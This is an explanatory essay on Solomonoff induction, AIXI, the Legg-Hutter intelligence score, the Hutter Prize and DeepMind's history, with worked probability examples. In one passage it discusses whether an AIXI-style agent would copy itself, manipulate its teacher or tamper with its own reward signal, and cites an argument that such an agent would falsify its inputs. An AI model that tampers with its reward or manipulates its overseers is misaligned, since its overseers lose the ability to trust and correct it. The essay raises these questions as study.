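# AIXI, Bayesian methods and the road to general artificial intelligence

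## How Solomonoff induction and AIXI work

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. It uses Bayesian inference over every world a computer could simulate, and plans its actions to gain reward. Its proponents hold that it is the right foundation for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to learn and perform most cognitive tasks that people can. Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024), in the textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior". Critics point to a long record of failed general AI projects. Some expect programmes built on Bayesian reasoning and algorithmic information theory (the study of the shortest programs that produce given data) to fail too. Others deny that such theory produced the progress AI has made. There are also objections to the mathematics. For example, *A Decision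 Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes defining intelligence by performance across many environments but rejects the built-in preference for simple hypotheses. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argues that early AI researchers relied on logical deduction when they needed induction, and that their failure shows at most that they had the wrong approach or too little computing power.

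Ray Solomonoff, who took part in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that most histories treat as the birth of AI, published a general method of prediction in 1964 and proved its central guarantee in 1978. Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed a closely related measure of complexity in the mid-1960s. Marcus Hutter extended the theory from prediction to action in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), where he conceded in the abstract that his agent, AIXI, could not be computed. His 2005 book gave a fuller set of proofs. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) then used the same components to define a measure of machine intelligence. The research programme that takes AIXI as its ideal is usually called Universal AI, and the 2024 textbook is its current standard introduction.

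### Bayes' rule and the missing prior

Suppose a coin has two heads, two tails or one of each, and it lands heads four times in a row. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis under Hutter, introduces Bayes' rule with this case. Before any toss, give each of the three hypotheses a probability of 1/3. These starting probabilities are the prior. A double-headed coin was certain to land heads four times, a fair coin had a chance of 1/16 of doing so, and a double-tailed coin had no chance at all. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior of each hypothesis by the chance that the hypothesis gave to the data, then rescales the products so that they add up to one:

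P(h | D) = P(D | h) · P(h) / Σ_h′ P(D | h′) · P(h′)

Here h is a hypothesis, D is the data, and the sum runs over all the hypotheses. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the data. After the four heads, the posterior is 16/17 for the double-headed coin, 1/17 for the fair one and zero for the double-tailed one.

A Bayesian predicts the next toss by averaging the forecasts of all the hypotheses, weighted by their posteriors. This gives heads a probability of 16/17 × 1 + 1/17 × 1/2, or 33/34. Using only the most likely hypothesis would ignore the 1/17 chance that the coin is fair. A predictor that averages in this way is called a Bayesian mixture. Solomonoff induction is a Bayesian mixture over a vastly larger set of hypotheses.

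Bayes' rule is undisputed as arithmetic, but statisticians still disagree about where the prior should come from. Legg shows that giving every hypothesis equal probability is not reliably neutral, because the result depends on how the hypotheses are described. Merging "biased towards heads" and "biased towards tails" into "biased" raises the fair coin's probability from 1/3 to 1/2, although nobody has learned anything. Similarly, a uniform distribution over a coin's bias is not uniform over the square root of that bias. Over an infinite list of hypotheses, equal probabilities are impossible, since any positive probability, repeated forever, adds up to more than one. A large data set usually outweighs the prior, but the prior still matters when the data set is small, or when it is moderate and the set of hypotheses is very rich. A general learner starts with little data and a very rich set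 of hypotheses, so its choice of prior matters.

Bayesians would like a single prior, fixed in advance, that works for every problem. Legg finds two hints in old philosophical maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every hypothesis that fits the observations. In Bayesian terms, this means that no hypothesis may start with probability zero, because updating multiplies the prior and so can never raise it from zero. William of Ockham's razor, in its modern form, is the advice to consider the simplest consistent hypothesis the most likely. For example, the odd numbers fit the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 and give 9 as the next term. The formula 2n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) fits equally well but gives 33. Almost nobody would bet on 33. Turning that reluctance into a prior requires a numerical measure of a hypothesis's complexity.

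### Programs as hypotheses

Solomonoff used computer programs as his hypotheses. Any data set can be written as a string of bits, and any fully precise account of how the bits arise can be written as a program that generates either the bits or the probability of each next bit. The programs all run on a fixed reference machine, U, which is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Legg suggests picturing an ordinary computer with infinite memory that never breaks down.

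The complexity of a string is then the length of the shortest program that outputs it:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

where ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits. This is the Kolmogorov complexity of x. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a few lines of code can loop a trillion times and print a zero on each pass. A long string with no pattern has a high K, roughly its own length. Most strings are of this second sort, as simple counting shows: there are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of n bits have a description that saves more than ten bits.

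The definition extends from strings to sources. A source, written ν, is a rule that assigns a probability to every string, and K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that specifies the rule. A million tosses of a fair coin will almost certainly yield a string that nobody can compress, yet the source "fair coin" is about as simple as sources get. The theory can therefore handle noise, because only the description of the process has to be short, and the string it produces can be irregular.

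An obvious worry is that program length depends on the programming language. The invariance theorem limits the damage. Let U and U′ be two universal machines. Because U′ can run any program, some program c bits long makes it imitate U. Put that imitator in front of the shortest program for x on U and the result is a program for x on U′. So

K_U′(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c

and the same argument runs in the other direction with another constant. The constant depends on the two machines and not on x. For a string whose complexity runs to millions of bits, a translator of a few thousand bits hardly matters. For a short string the constant can swamp everything else, and the theorem sets no limit on how large it may be. Legg and Hutter write that it will be small for reasonable machines, which leaves open what counts as reasonable; for an agent that acts, a badly chosen machine can do lasting harm.

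With complexity in hand, the universal prior is short to state. A source ν gets the weight

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

so that each extra bit of description halves the weight. The halving is less arbitrary than it may look. If a coin toss decides every bit of a program, then the chance of hitting on one particular program of length ℓ is exactly 2^(−ℓ). The theory also requires that no valid program be the beginning of another valid program, and this keeps the sum of all the weights from exceeding one. Every computable source has some shortest program, so every one of them gets a weight above zero, as Epicurus would want, and the weights shrink with complexity, as Ockham would want.

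Averaging all the sources with these weights gives the universal mixture,

ξ(x) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x)

which is the probability that the data begin with the string x. Solomonoff induction is prediction with this mixture: the probability that the next bit is 0, after x, is ξ(x0) / ξ(x). Solomonoff's formula of 1964 looks different. It adds up 2^(−ℓ(p)) over every program p whose output begins with x, which is the chance that a machine fed with random bits would print x first. Leonid Levin developed the mixture form in the 1970s, and the two versions never differ by more than a constant factor. (Both fall slightly short of being true probabilities, since some programs stop or run on without printing anything more, and their share of the weight leaks away. Mathematicians call such a defective probability a semimeasure.)

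The universal prior also deals with the problem of giving hypotheses equal shares of probability, up to a constant factor. Describing a coin by the square root of its bias adds only the few bits needed to write "square root", so a one-to-one relabelling like this changes each hypothesis's weight by at most a fixed factor.

### A worked example: what comes after 010101

Suppose we consider only three hypotheses about a source that has printed 010101 so far: it alternates forever, it alternates for six bits and then prints only ones, or it is a fair coin. Suppose also that the shortest programs for these are 5, 12 and 3 bits long, respectively. These lengths are invented; real ones would be longer and would depend on the reference machine.

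| Hypothesis | Program length | Prior weight | Chance it gave to 010101 | Product, in units of 1/4096 | Posterior | Chance that the next bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate forever | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1 | 128 | 128/137 | 1 |
| Alternate for six bits, then all ones | 12 bits | 1/4096 | 1 | 1 | 1/137 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1/64 | 8 | 8/137 | 1/2 |

The mixture gives the next bit a probability of (128 + 0 + 4)/137 = 132/137 of being 0, or about 96 per cent.

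Before any data, the fair coin had the largest share of the total weight, 512 parts in 641 or about 80 per cent, because its program was the shortest. Six bits of data cut its weight by a factor of 64 and left the weights of the two deterministic hypotheses unchanged. Counting bits gives the same result. Sending the string 010101 as "alternate forever" takes only the 5 bits for the rule. Sending it using the fair coin takes 3 bits for the rule and 6 for the tosses, 9 in all. The products in the table are 2 raised to minus these totals, which is why the literature treats good prediction and good compression as the same thing.

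The hypothesis that the pattern breaks after six bits fits the data as well as "alternate forever" does. Its product is 1/128 as large only because its program is 7 bits longer. If the seventh bit is 1, the product for "alternate forever" drops to zero, the fair coin's product halves to 4, and the probability of the broken pattern rises from 1/137 to 1/5. That probability reaches 1/3 after a second 1 and 2/3 after a fourth. The list of hypotheses and the prior stay the same throughout.

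### Solomonoff's error bound

With all computable sources in the mixture rather than three, how well does it predict? Let μ be the true source, unknown to the predictor. At step t, let S_t be the expected squared gap between the probability that the mixture gives to the next bit being 0 and the probability that μ gives to it. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that, for every computable μ,

S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + … ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ)

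The left-hand side has infinitely many terms, but the right-hand side is a fixed number, about 0.35 times the complexity of the source, K(μ). The total error therefore stays below this bound however long the sequence runs. If the source takes 100 bits to describe, the total cannot exceed about 35. Each step at which the predictor's probabilities are off by 0.1 adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the total, so there can be at most about 3,500 such steps.

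The reason is quite simple. The true source is itself one of the sources in the mixture, where it has the weight 2^(−K(μ)), and none of the other terms in the sum is negative. Hence, for every string x,

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x)

Whatever the data, the mixture gave them at least this fixed fraction of the probability that the true source gave them. Both predictors can be scored by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The inequality then means that the mixture's total log loss never exceeds that of the true source by more than K(μ) bits. At a step where the mixture's probability differs from the true one by d, its expected loss exceeds the true source's by at least about 2.9 × d² bits, and at no step is its expected loss lower than the true source's. An infinite run of sizeable gaps would therefore push the expected total excess above K(μ) bits,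 so the gaps have to shrink. In the example above, if the source really does alternate forever, the mixture loses at most 5 bits in total, over any number of steps.

The number of wrong predictions is also bounded. If a forecaster who knew μ would make E errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most E plus a term of order √E (Leike and Hutter, 2015, *On the Computability of AIXI*, citing Hutter's earlier work).

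The guarantee requires the source to be computable, though it may be random. It limits the total error but not when errors occur, so some may come very late. The limit also grows with the number of bits needed to describe the source, so a source that takes a billion bits to describe has a correspondingly large limit. The guarantee applies only to the exact mixture. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) restates it in its current form and shows that a predictor that differs only slightly from the mixture can have errors that grow exponentially with K(μ) in rare environments, although its average performance is barely worse.

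### From prediction to action

A chess player, unlike someone predicting the motion of planets, affects what happens next, and so has to choose moves as well as foresee replies. To describe such problems, Hutter uses the standard framework of reinforcement learning, in which an agent and an environment take turns. In cycle k the agent takes an action aₖ, and the environment returns an observation oₖ and a numerical reward rₖ. In chess the observation might be the state of the board, and the reward +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule that determines which action the agent takes after each possible history. The environment is also a rule, which turns past actions into observations and rewards, possibly with an element of chance.

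If the agent knew the environment, the problem would have a known solution. Legg illustrates this with a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for a correct guess. A player who knows that the coins are fair will guess "one" every time and win half the time. In longer games the player must look ahead through a tree of actions and responses, and Richard Bellman's work on sequential decisions in the 1950s shows how to find the best policy. But a general agent doesn't know the environment, so Hutter followed Solomonoff and replaced the known environment in the formula with a universal mixture over all computable environments.

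The result fits on one line. In cycle k, with a lifetime of m cycles, AIXI takes the action

aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

It is easiest to read from the right.

The last sum runs over programs q, each a candidate environment that takes the actions a₁ to aₘ and outputs a series of observations and rewards. It adds up the weights 2^(−ℓ(q)) of the programs whose output matches one particular series, o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ. The early part of that series has already happened, and AIXI learns only by excluding programs that would have output something else. The later part is one possible future, and its weight is the total weight of the remaining programs that lead to it. Every q is deterministic, but the sum also covers environments that involve chance, since Hutter treats these as mixtures of deterministic ones.

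The square bracket is the reward that this future would bring, from the present cycle to the end of the agent's life.

In front of the bracket, the sums over oₖrₖ and the maximisations over actions alternate. Each sum averages over what the environment might return next, and each "max" stands for the agent's own best choice at that point. The order is essential. The agent will choose action k + 1 only after it has seen the response to action k, so the maximisation for k + 1 has to stand inside the sum for k. A chess program searches a similar tree, except that it assumes the worst reply from the opponent where AIXI takes an average. The "arg max" at the front returns the best action itself and not its value. (The weights do not add up to one, but rescaling them would multiply every action's value by the same number and leave the choice unchanged.)

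AIXI will explore even though its formula has no separate term for curiosity. An action that earns no reward now may reveal which programs to discard, and AIXI can use that information to choose later actions. The expectimax tree includes those later choices, so the value of the information already counts towards the value of the first action.

Someone has to choose the lifetime m, and the choice can change which agent earns more. Legg compares one agent that immediately finds a way to earn 0.5 per cycle and sticks with it, and another that spends 90 cycles searching, earning 0.1 per cycle on average, and then earns 1 per cycle. After 100 cycles, the first agent has earned 50 and the second 19. After 1,000 cycles, the first has earned 500 and the second 919. Many versions of AIXI replace the fixed lifetime with a discount, which multiplies each future reward by a factor that gets smaller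 the later the reward comes. If the factor is α for one cycle ahead, α² for two and so on, the second agent does better only when α exceeds about 0.991.

Solomonoff's rapid convergence does not, in general, carry over to the agent, as two of Legg's examples show. In one, the agent faces two unmarked doors and cannot go back after choosing. Behind one door is plentiful reward forever, and behind the other there is none. AIXI can only guess, like any other agent that has not been told which door is which. In the other example, only one of N buttons gives a reward. With 1,024 buttons, identifying the right one takes only about 10 bits, but an agent with no hint will press about 500 wrong ones on average before finding it. For a predictor, 10 bits of complexity would cap the total squared error at about 3.5, whereas an agent's mistakes can grow as 2^K(μ) because it learns only about the actions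 it tries.

Hutter proved a weaker result that if some agent can approach the best possible performance in every environment of a class, then an AIXI-style agent with a mixture over that class will approach it too. The theorem does not establish how quickly this happens. In 2008, Legg called the lack of general results on speed a significant weakness in the theory.

### The Legg-Hutter score

AIXI maximises expected reward under a particular weighting of environments, and the same weighting can serve to grade any other agent. Legg and Hutter started from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as

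Υ(π) = Σ_{μ ∈ E} 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the policy of the agent under test, and V(π, μ) is its expected total reward in environment μ. E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, a limit that removes the need to pick a lifetime or a discount. The agent's score is its average success across these environments, weighted by 2^(−K(μ)) so that simpler ones count for more. Legg and Hutter include only computable environments because nobody could test an agent on a computer in any other kind, and because there is no evidence that the physical universe is uncomputable.

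One of their examples compares Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, with a crude learner. Deep Blue scores close to the maximum in chess, but chess is a fairly complex environment, so its weight is small, and Deep Blue earns little reward in any other. The learner keeps a table of which action earned reward after which observation, and repeats the best one nine times out of ten. It finds some regularity to exploit in almost every environment, so its overall score is higher. A tiny improvement across many simple environments outweighs mastery of a complicated one, and whether that is desirable depends on what one wants the word "intelligence" to mean.

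Legg and Hutter weight each environment by its complexity, not its difficulty. A complex environment can still be easy if it pays the full reward whatever the agent does. They chose complexity because they want to reward agents for applying Ockham's razor correctly on average, even if it leads to disaster in a particular case. In their example, a man lays out twenty banknotes and asks "yes or no?" over each. "Yes" wins the note every time until the thirteenth round, when it gets the player shot. Answering "yes" in that round is still the intelligent choice given what the player knows, though a less intelligent player who missed the pattern might survive by luck. The objection to Ockham's razor in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* also applies here. Anyone who sees no reason to expect simple worlds has no reason to accept the weights, and the ranking of agents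 depends on them.

AIXI has the highest possible score by construction, because the score is an average that AIXI is defined to maximise. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as the upper bound of the measure, and adds that the main problem is that neither AIXI nor the measure is computable.

### What no program can compute

Solomonoff induction and AIXI are incomputable, which means that no program can compute the answer, however much time it gets. This is because of the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop.

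To see how this makes K(x) uncomputable, suppose we have a 12-bit program that prints x and want to know whether a shorter one exists. We can run the few thousand shorter programs side by side and eliminate any that stop with the wrong output. After a century, some are still running. Any of these might yet print x and stop, and there is no general method for telling which never will. If one prints x and stops, our estimate of K(x) falls. Our estimates therefore approach K(x) from above, but we have no general way to prove that they have reached it.

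The universal mixture can be approximated from below. As the programs run longer, more of them turn out to print x, so the running total for ξ(x) rises toward the true value, with no indication of how far it still has to go. The probability of the next bit is harder to approximate because it is a ratio of two such totals, and the ratio can rise or fall as they grow at different rates. It still converges, and Leike and Hutter call a quantity of this kind limit-computable. A program can print successive estimates that converge to the right answer, but nobody can know when they are close.

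In its standard form, with an infinite horizon, AIXI is not even limit-computable. Hutter had described it as limit-computable in 2012, but he and Jan Leike corrected this three years later. One obstacle is that two actions may have exactly the same value. Either choice is then fine, but a program that compares ever-better estimates can never establish that the tie is exact. The other is that the usual definition of value over an infinite future counts only futures in which the stream of observations never stops, and checking that something never stops is a harder form of the halting problem. Accepting any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best removes the need to detect exact ties, and defining value step by step removes the condition that observations never stop. With both changes, the agent is limit-computable. Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal should meet this standard,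 because otherwise it would be useless as a guide to practical research.

Recent papers still make this distinction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which builds on Hutter's framework, notes that a program can approximate the universal mixture from below but not the AIXI agent. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which studies how to define value when the mixture's probabilities sum to less than one, also treats it as established that a version of AIXI within ε of optimal is limit-computable. Because the weights in the Legg-Hutter score depend on K, which is incomputable, nobody can calculate the exact score of even a simple agent.

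AIXI is incomputable because it uses a mixture over all programs, which is also what makes it universal. Planning in a known computable environment doesn't have this problem. Leike and Hutter show that a program can find a policy within any chosen margin of the best. The search may be impractical, since with four actions and ten possible responses per cycle, a plan twenty cycles deep has about 10^32 branches. But it is finite, and a faster machine would get through more of it. To make an agent that can run, a designer has to leave some programs out of the mixture or limit the time spent testing them, as Hutter did in a time-limited variant in his 2000 paper.

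## The case that AIXI is the right foundation

No computer can run AIXI, but its proponents make three claims for it as a foundation for building general AI. The most modest is that AIXI defines the goal, because its formula specifies exactly what a general learning agent should do. A stronger claim is that AIXI sets an upper bound that no real agent can exceed, so we can judge real agents by how close they come to it. The strongest is that AIXI is a blueprint, and that the way to build general AI is to approximate it.

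In his 2012 review, Hutter called AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem (the quotation marks are his). He conceded that it was more a definition than an algorithm, but still described it as a gold standard for practical programs to aim for. Legg was more cautious in his 2008 thesis. He held that AIXI describes ideal machine intelligence and sets an upper limit on it, but he treated scaling AIXI down as only one route to intelligent machines, alongside simulating the brain and running artificial evolution.

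Jürgen Schmidhuber, who sat on Legg's thesis committee, comes close to making the blueprint claim, but about designs related to AIXI. His designs from the early 2000s draw on the same mathematics but also take into account how long a program takes to run. One of them, the speed prior, gives less weight to hypotheses that are slow to compute. Solomonoff argued for basing AI on probabilistic induction decades before AIXI existed, and his theory of prediction underlies all three claims.

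Tim Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *From AGI to ASI*, the fullest recent statement of the case, in June 2026 and have since revised it. Its fourteen authors include Hutter, Legg, Laurent Orseau and Cole Wyeth. The paper adopts the definition and the bound but argues only tentatively for the blueprint.

### A definition of the target

Hutter thinks the key problem in AI is that researchers have no agreed definition of intelligence. Without one, they keep repeating the same arguments and cannot tell whether the field is making progress. He compares this with the crisis in mathematics after Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in informal set theory, which mathematicians resolved by agreeing on formal axioms. He also notes that other vague ideas, such as energy, temperature and infinity, became productive once somebody defined them rigorously. Legg complains that AI textbooks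 rarely examine the concept of intelligence. They usually mention the Turing test, remark that the concept is poorly defined, and move on to algorithms.

Many researchers would object that intelligence is too messy for a formula. Hutter agrees that a model of human intelligence will probably be messy, but thinks that ideal rational behaviour need not be. The rule z → z² + c, applied repeatedly, generates an endlessly intricate fractal, and the complexity of chemistry follows from a compact physical theory. These examples show that a short formula can have very complicated consequences, but not that intelligence has such a formula. The history of temperature also gives each side some support. Thermodynamics eventually supplied a rigorous definition, but people had already built and improved thermometers for some two centuries, so a field can make a lot of progress with a rough measure of its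 target.

A definition of intelligence could still help people build intelligent agents. Legg's example is artificial evolution, in which a program generates many candidate agents, keeps the fittest and varies them. Natural evolution selects for the spread of genes, and intelligence helps with that only in some niches. A programmer could select for intelligence directly, given a way to score it. Legg suggests basing the score on the Legg-Hutter measure. The programmer would test agents on trivial problems first, then add harder ones while checking that the agents can still solve the easy ones. Legg admits that nobody knows how well this would work.

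A formal definition also lets people study an agent before anyone can build it, even if the definition is not a blueprint. Hutter lists questions about a robot with AIXI for a brain, such as whether it would copy itself, manipulate its teacher or tamper with its own reward signal. On tampering he guessed "likely no", because the robot would lose reward in the long run, but he pointed readers to a 2011 paper in which Mark Ring and Orseau argued that a reward-maximising agent able to falsify its own inputs would do so. This disagreement shows the value of the definition, because both sides can identify the assumption they disagree on.

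### One formula for learning, planning and exploration

Engineers often build a learning agent with separate parts for modelling the world, planning, and making the agent try new things. *From AGI to ASI* describes the three underlying problems as acting under uncertainty, giving up reward now for more reward later, and deciding when to explore. The AIXI formula deals with all three and needs no separate part for exploration.

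AIXI seeks information only when it expects that information to improve its later decisions, and it stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its environment. This is an advantage over the common method of giving an agent extra reward whenever it observes something unexpected. An agent built that way could collect the bonus forever by watching television static, because random noise never becomes predictable.

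Hutter makes a much broader claim, that AIXI has all or most of the abilities we associate with rational intelligence. Planning and learning are explicit in the formula. He had a proof that AIXI would learn to use a teacher's instruction. Most of the other abilities, including creativity and logical reasoning, would have to emerge because they help AIXI earn reward. Logic has no special place in the design. Hutter regards it as the limiting case of inductive reasoning, where probabilities are very close to 0 or 1, and expects that AIXI would learn to reason logically if doing so increased its reward. He argues that this view of logic also refutes the claim that Gödel's incompleteness theorem proves the mind is not a machine, since that claim depends on the mind making infallible deductions.

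Hutter acknowledged that most of this was unproven in 2012. He could report only "weak and limited" results even for prediction, although one would expect an agent that contains Solomonoff induction to predict optimally when it is rewarded for correct predictions.

AIXI may also lose its unity when it is turned into a working program. The most powerful approximation Hutter could cite, MC-AIXI-CTW, combined a predictor from data compression with a search method that had recently succeeded in computer Go. It learned to play noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a version of Pac-Man without being told the rules, an impressive range for one program. But its designers had to choose the predictor and planner separately, much as other engineers do. Hutter's more defensible claim is that the theory helps us understand AI. He compares it to superstring theory in physics, as a candidate for unifying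 a field, and says it lets us see the many existing AI methods as approximations to one ideal.

### Weaker assumptions about the world

Standard reinforcement learning theory usually assumes that the next observation depends only on the present state and the chosen action (the Markov property), that the rules stay the same over time (stationarity), and that the agent can always return to situations it has left (ergodicity). Real problems often violate these assumptions. A poker player needs to remember how an opponent bet an hour ago, markets change, and a robot that falls down a lift shaft cannot get back out.

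AIXI needs none of these assumptions. It requires only that the environment be computable, which includes worlds that change, allow irreversible mistakes, or contain other computable minds. If a computer could in principle simulate every physical process that uses finite resources, then every physically possible environment is in the class. *From AGI to ASI* notes that most scientists accept this conjecture, but that Roger Penrose has suggested that consciousness may involve physics that no computer could simulate.

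AIXI assumes much less than usual about which worlds are possible, but more about how probable each one is. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, has a guarantee for every finite environment that meets its conditions, provided it tries every action often enough. AIXI's guarantee is an average over environments that gives simpler ones more weight, so its worth depends on whether one accepts those weights.

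The wider class also makes success harder to guarantee, as Legg's example of the two unmarked doors shows. The taxonomy of environments in his thesis identifies where universal agents do learn to behave optimally, and a central result gives this stronger guarantee under the familiar assumptions that the environment is Markov and ergodic. I don't think this refutes the argument for generality, since an agent may face irreversible choices whether or not its theory allows for them, but it does mean that AIXI covers more environments with weaker guarantees.

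*From AGI to ASI* considers the related objection that we need machines that do well in our world and should not care about their average performance over all computable worlds. Strictly limiting the theory to tasks of human interest would invalidate many of its optimality results and reintroduce strong assumptions. A softer option is to choose a reference machine on which the environments we care about have short programs. This keeps every environment in the class but makes the designer's judgement part of the definition.

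### Compression and the Hutter Prize

Proponents also argue that prediction, compression and understanding are closely tied. The link between the first two is a mathematical fact, as the bit-counting for the string 010101 illustrated. The link with understanding is more debatable. The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, a set of questions and answers about a competition that Hutter funds, gives two examples. The first is a thousand digits of π, which look random and can be compressed or continued only by someone who recognises them. The second is an encyclopaedia passage with twelve words missing. Pattern matching on nearby phrases is enough to guess a few of them, but another gap requires some grasp of counting, because the missing word is "two", the number of types of a certain code that the sentence goes on to list.

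Hutter launched the competition in 2006 with a 100-megabyte extract from Wikipedia, and in 2020 moved to a one-gigabyte extract called enwik9. Entrants must reproduce the file exactly. Under the rules of the Hutter Prize, the score is the combined size of the compression program and the self-extracting archive that it produces. The programs may not draw on any outside data or use a graphics processor. They may use at most 10 gigabytes of memory, and the time limit works out at about 49 hours on one core of the test laptop. If the old record is L bytes and the new one S, the winner receives

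€500,000 × (L − S) / L

provided that the improvement is at least one per cent. Winners must publish their source code, and the public has at least 30 days to check an entry before Hutter pays.

Counting the size of the program stops entrants from storing the file inside it. A program that contained all of enwik9 would need no further data, but it would be as long as enwik9. One that treated every possible file as equally likely would be tiny and would compress nothing. The best entry has to use regularities that save more bytes than they take to describe, which is the same trade-off between complexity and fit as in the universal prior.

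As of April 2026, the Hutter Prize record is 110,793,128 bytes, about a ninth the size of the original file, according to the competition's main page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set it in September 2024 with a program called *fx2-cmix*, which improved on Orav's previous record by 1.59 per cent and earned €7,950. People are still entering, and one later submission, *cmix-obias*, is derived from *fx2-cmix* and includes a small pretrained neural network whose weights take up only 23,002 bytes.

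The record for enwik9 fell by only about 5 per cent between 2019 and 2024. Orav and Knoll's changes included a new order for the Wikipedia articles and a transformation designed for their format, which are sensible ways to shrink this file but have little to do with general intelligence. The rules allow such tuning, but Hutter argues that large gains will have to come from programs that learn the regularities of language from the data, and that such programs will compress other texts well too.

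That defence has turned out partly right. Large neural networks do learn those regularities, and they compress text extremely well. Storing their weights would normally make the decompressor too big, but an entrant can avoid this by supplying only the short code for an untrained network. The network predicts the next piece of text, decodes it, trains on it and moves on. The compressor has already gone through the same steps, so both copies have the same weights at every point. According to the Hutter Prize answers, large transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, have achieved the best known compression of enwik9 in this way, but were too slow to qualify. The contest therefore excludes the systems that best support the link between compression and understanding, and mostly measures what an ordinary processor can do in two days.

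### The upper bound and the engine

*From AGI to ASI* is mainly about what might follow human-level AI. It places machines on a continuous scale of intelligence, using the Legg-Hutter score. AGI is a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is much higher on the scale and would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who worked on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The endpoint is Universal AI, in the form of AIXI. Forecasters can therefore approach superintelligence from below, by extrapolating from present systems, or from above, by working out what is true of the ideal.

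AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts with no data, whereas today's language models have already been trained on a large part of the internet. The fair comparison is therefore either between AIXI and the training method, or between the trained model and an AIXI given the same data. Even then, a specialised system may beat AIXI on a particular set of tests. AIXI's advantage is certain only as the set of tasks approaches the full range of computable environments.

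The report likens the theory to thermodynamics, which does not immediately yield a recipe for a modern combustion engine. This comparison weakens the case for AIXI as a foundation, because engineers had been building steam engines for more than a century when Sadi Carnot worked out the limit on their efficiency in 1824. It also makes AIXI seem more useful for measuring progress than it is. An engineer can calculate Carnot's limit from two temperatures. An engine working between 900 and 300 kelvin can turn at most two thirds of its heat into work, so if it manages one third, the engineer knows how much room there is for improvement. AIXI's score is a proven upper bound, but nobody can yet use it this way, because neither that score nor an AI system's own is computable. AIXI also has unlimited computation, so the best machine that physics allows might fall far short of it.

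The theory plays a small part in the report's forecasts, which rest mainly on the growth of effective compute, the amount of computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The report estimates that effective compute grows roughly tenfold every year, by multiplying factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for better algorithms. It says that it does not use the Legg-Hutter score literally. The theory adds a reason to think that intelligence can exceed the human level, and a precise account of what greater intelligence would mean.

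### From Legg's thesis to DeepMind

The blueprint claim is the one that can be tested in practice. Legg reported in 2008 that efforts to scale AIXI down had not produced any practical algorithm that mainstream researchers had adopted. His thesis contains one of the modest spin-offs, a useful refinement of an existing method but far from a universal agent. Many reinforcement learning programs revise their estimates of future reward after every step, and a programmer has to tune the size of these revisions by hand. Hutter had derived a formula for the size, which Legg tested on small artificial problems. On a grid of 70 squares with a wind that pushed the agent off course, the new method ended with more reward than the best hand-tuned version of a standard algorithm, but it needed 1.7 times as much computation per step.

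Two years later Legg founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought the company in 2014, and Hutter later joined it as a senior researcher. In his thesis, Legg also thanks Daan Wierstra, Tom Schaul, Alex Graves and Orseau, who all later worked at DeepMind. Legg had written that talk of truly intelligent machines was almost taboo among researchers, and that he wanted to make it a scientific subject. DeepMind was unusual at the time in openly aiming to build general AI.

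In 2012, Hutter wrote that it would be "sensational" if a single algorithm could learn hundreds of 1980s arcade games by trial and error, and he thought a variant of MC-AIXI-CTW might do it. In 2015, DeepMind published an agent that learned 49 Atari games from the screen and the score, with the same network design and settings for each game. Legg was a co-author, as was Joel Veness, who had led the work on MC-AIXI-CTW.

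The goal was very close to Hutter's, and scoring one agent across many environments is close in spirit to the Legg-Hutter measure. But DeepMind's agent used Q-learning, which dates from 1989, with a deep neural network. It had no Bayesian mixture over programs, did not search through future moves, and explored by sometimes pressing a button at random. On this evidence, DeepMind got some of its people, much of Legg's ambition and perhaps a way of thinking about tests from universal AI, but not the algorithm.

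Legg suggested in his thesis that a breakthrough was perhaps more likely to come from somebody first discovering an elegant algorithm that could efficiently predict many kinds of sequences. Theorists would then work out what kind of simplicity it exploited.

*From AGI to ASI* is equally frank, which carries weight because Hutter and Legg co-wrote it. It says that practical algorithms that scale remain elusive and that universal AI theory was arguably not the main driver of modern AI. It also suggests that pretraining large language models may be a step towards the same ideal, but calls the arguments for this neither complete nor conclusive. It adds that people may build a practical superintelligence before anyone has unified the theory with the engineering.

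## General AI projects from 1956 to 2012 and their results

Between 1956 and 2012, governments, companies and universities paid for many attempts to build a general AI. None succeeded, although several produced tools that people still use. Sceptics cite this record when they predict that the next ambitious design will fail too. Hutter replies that the early researchers chose deduction where they needed induction. Whether he is right depends on what the projects tried.

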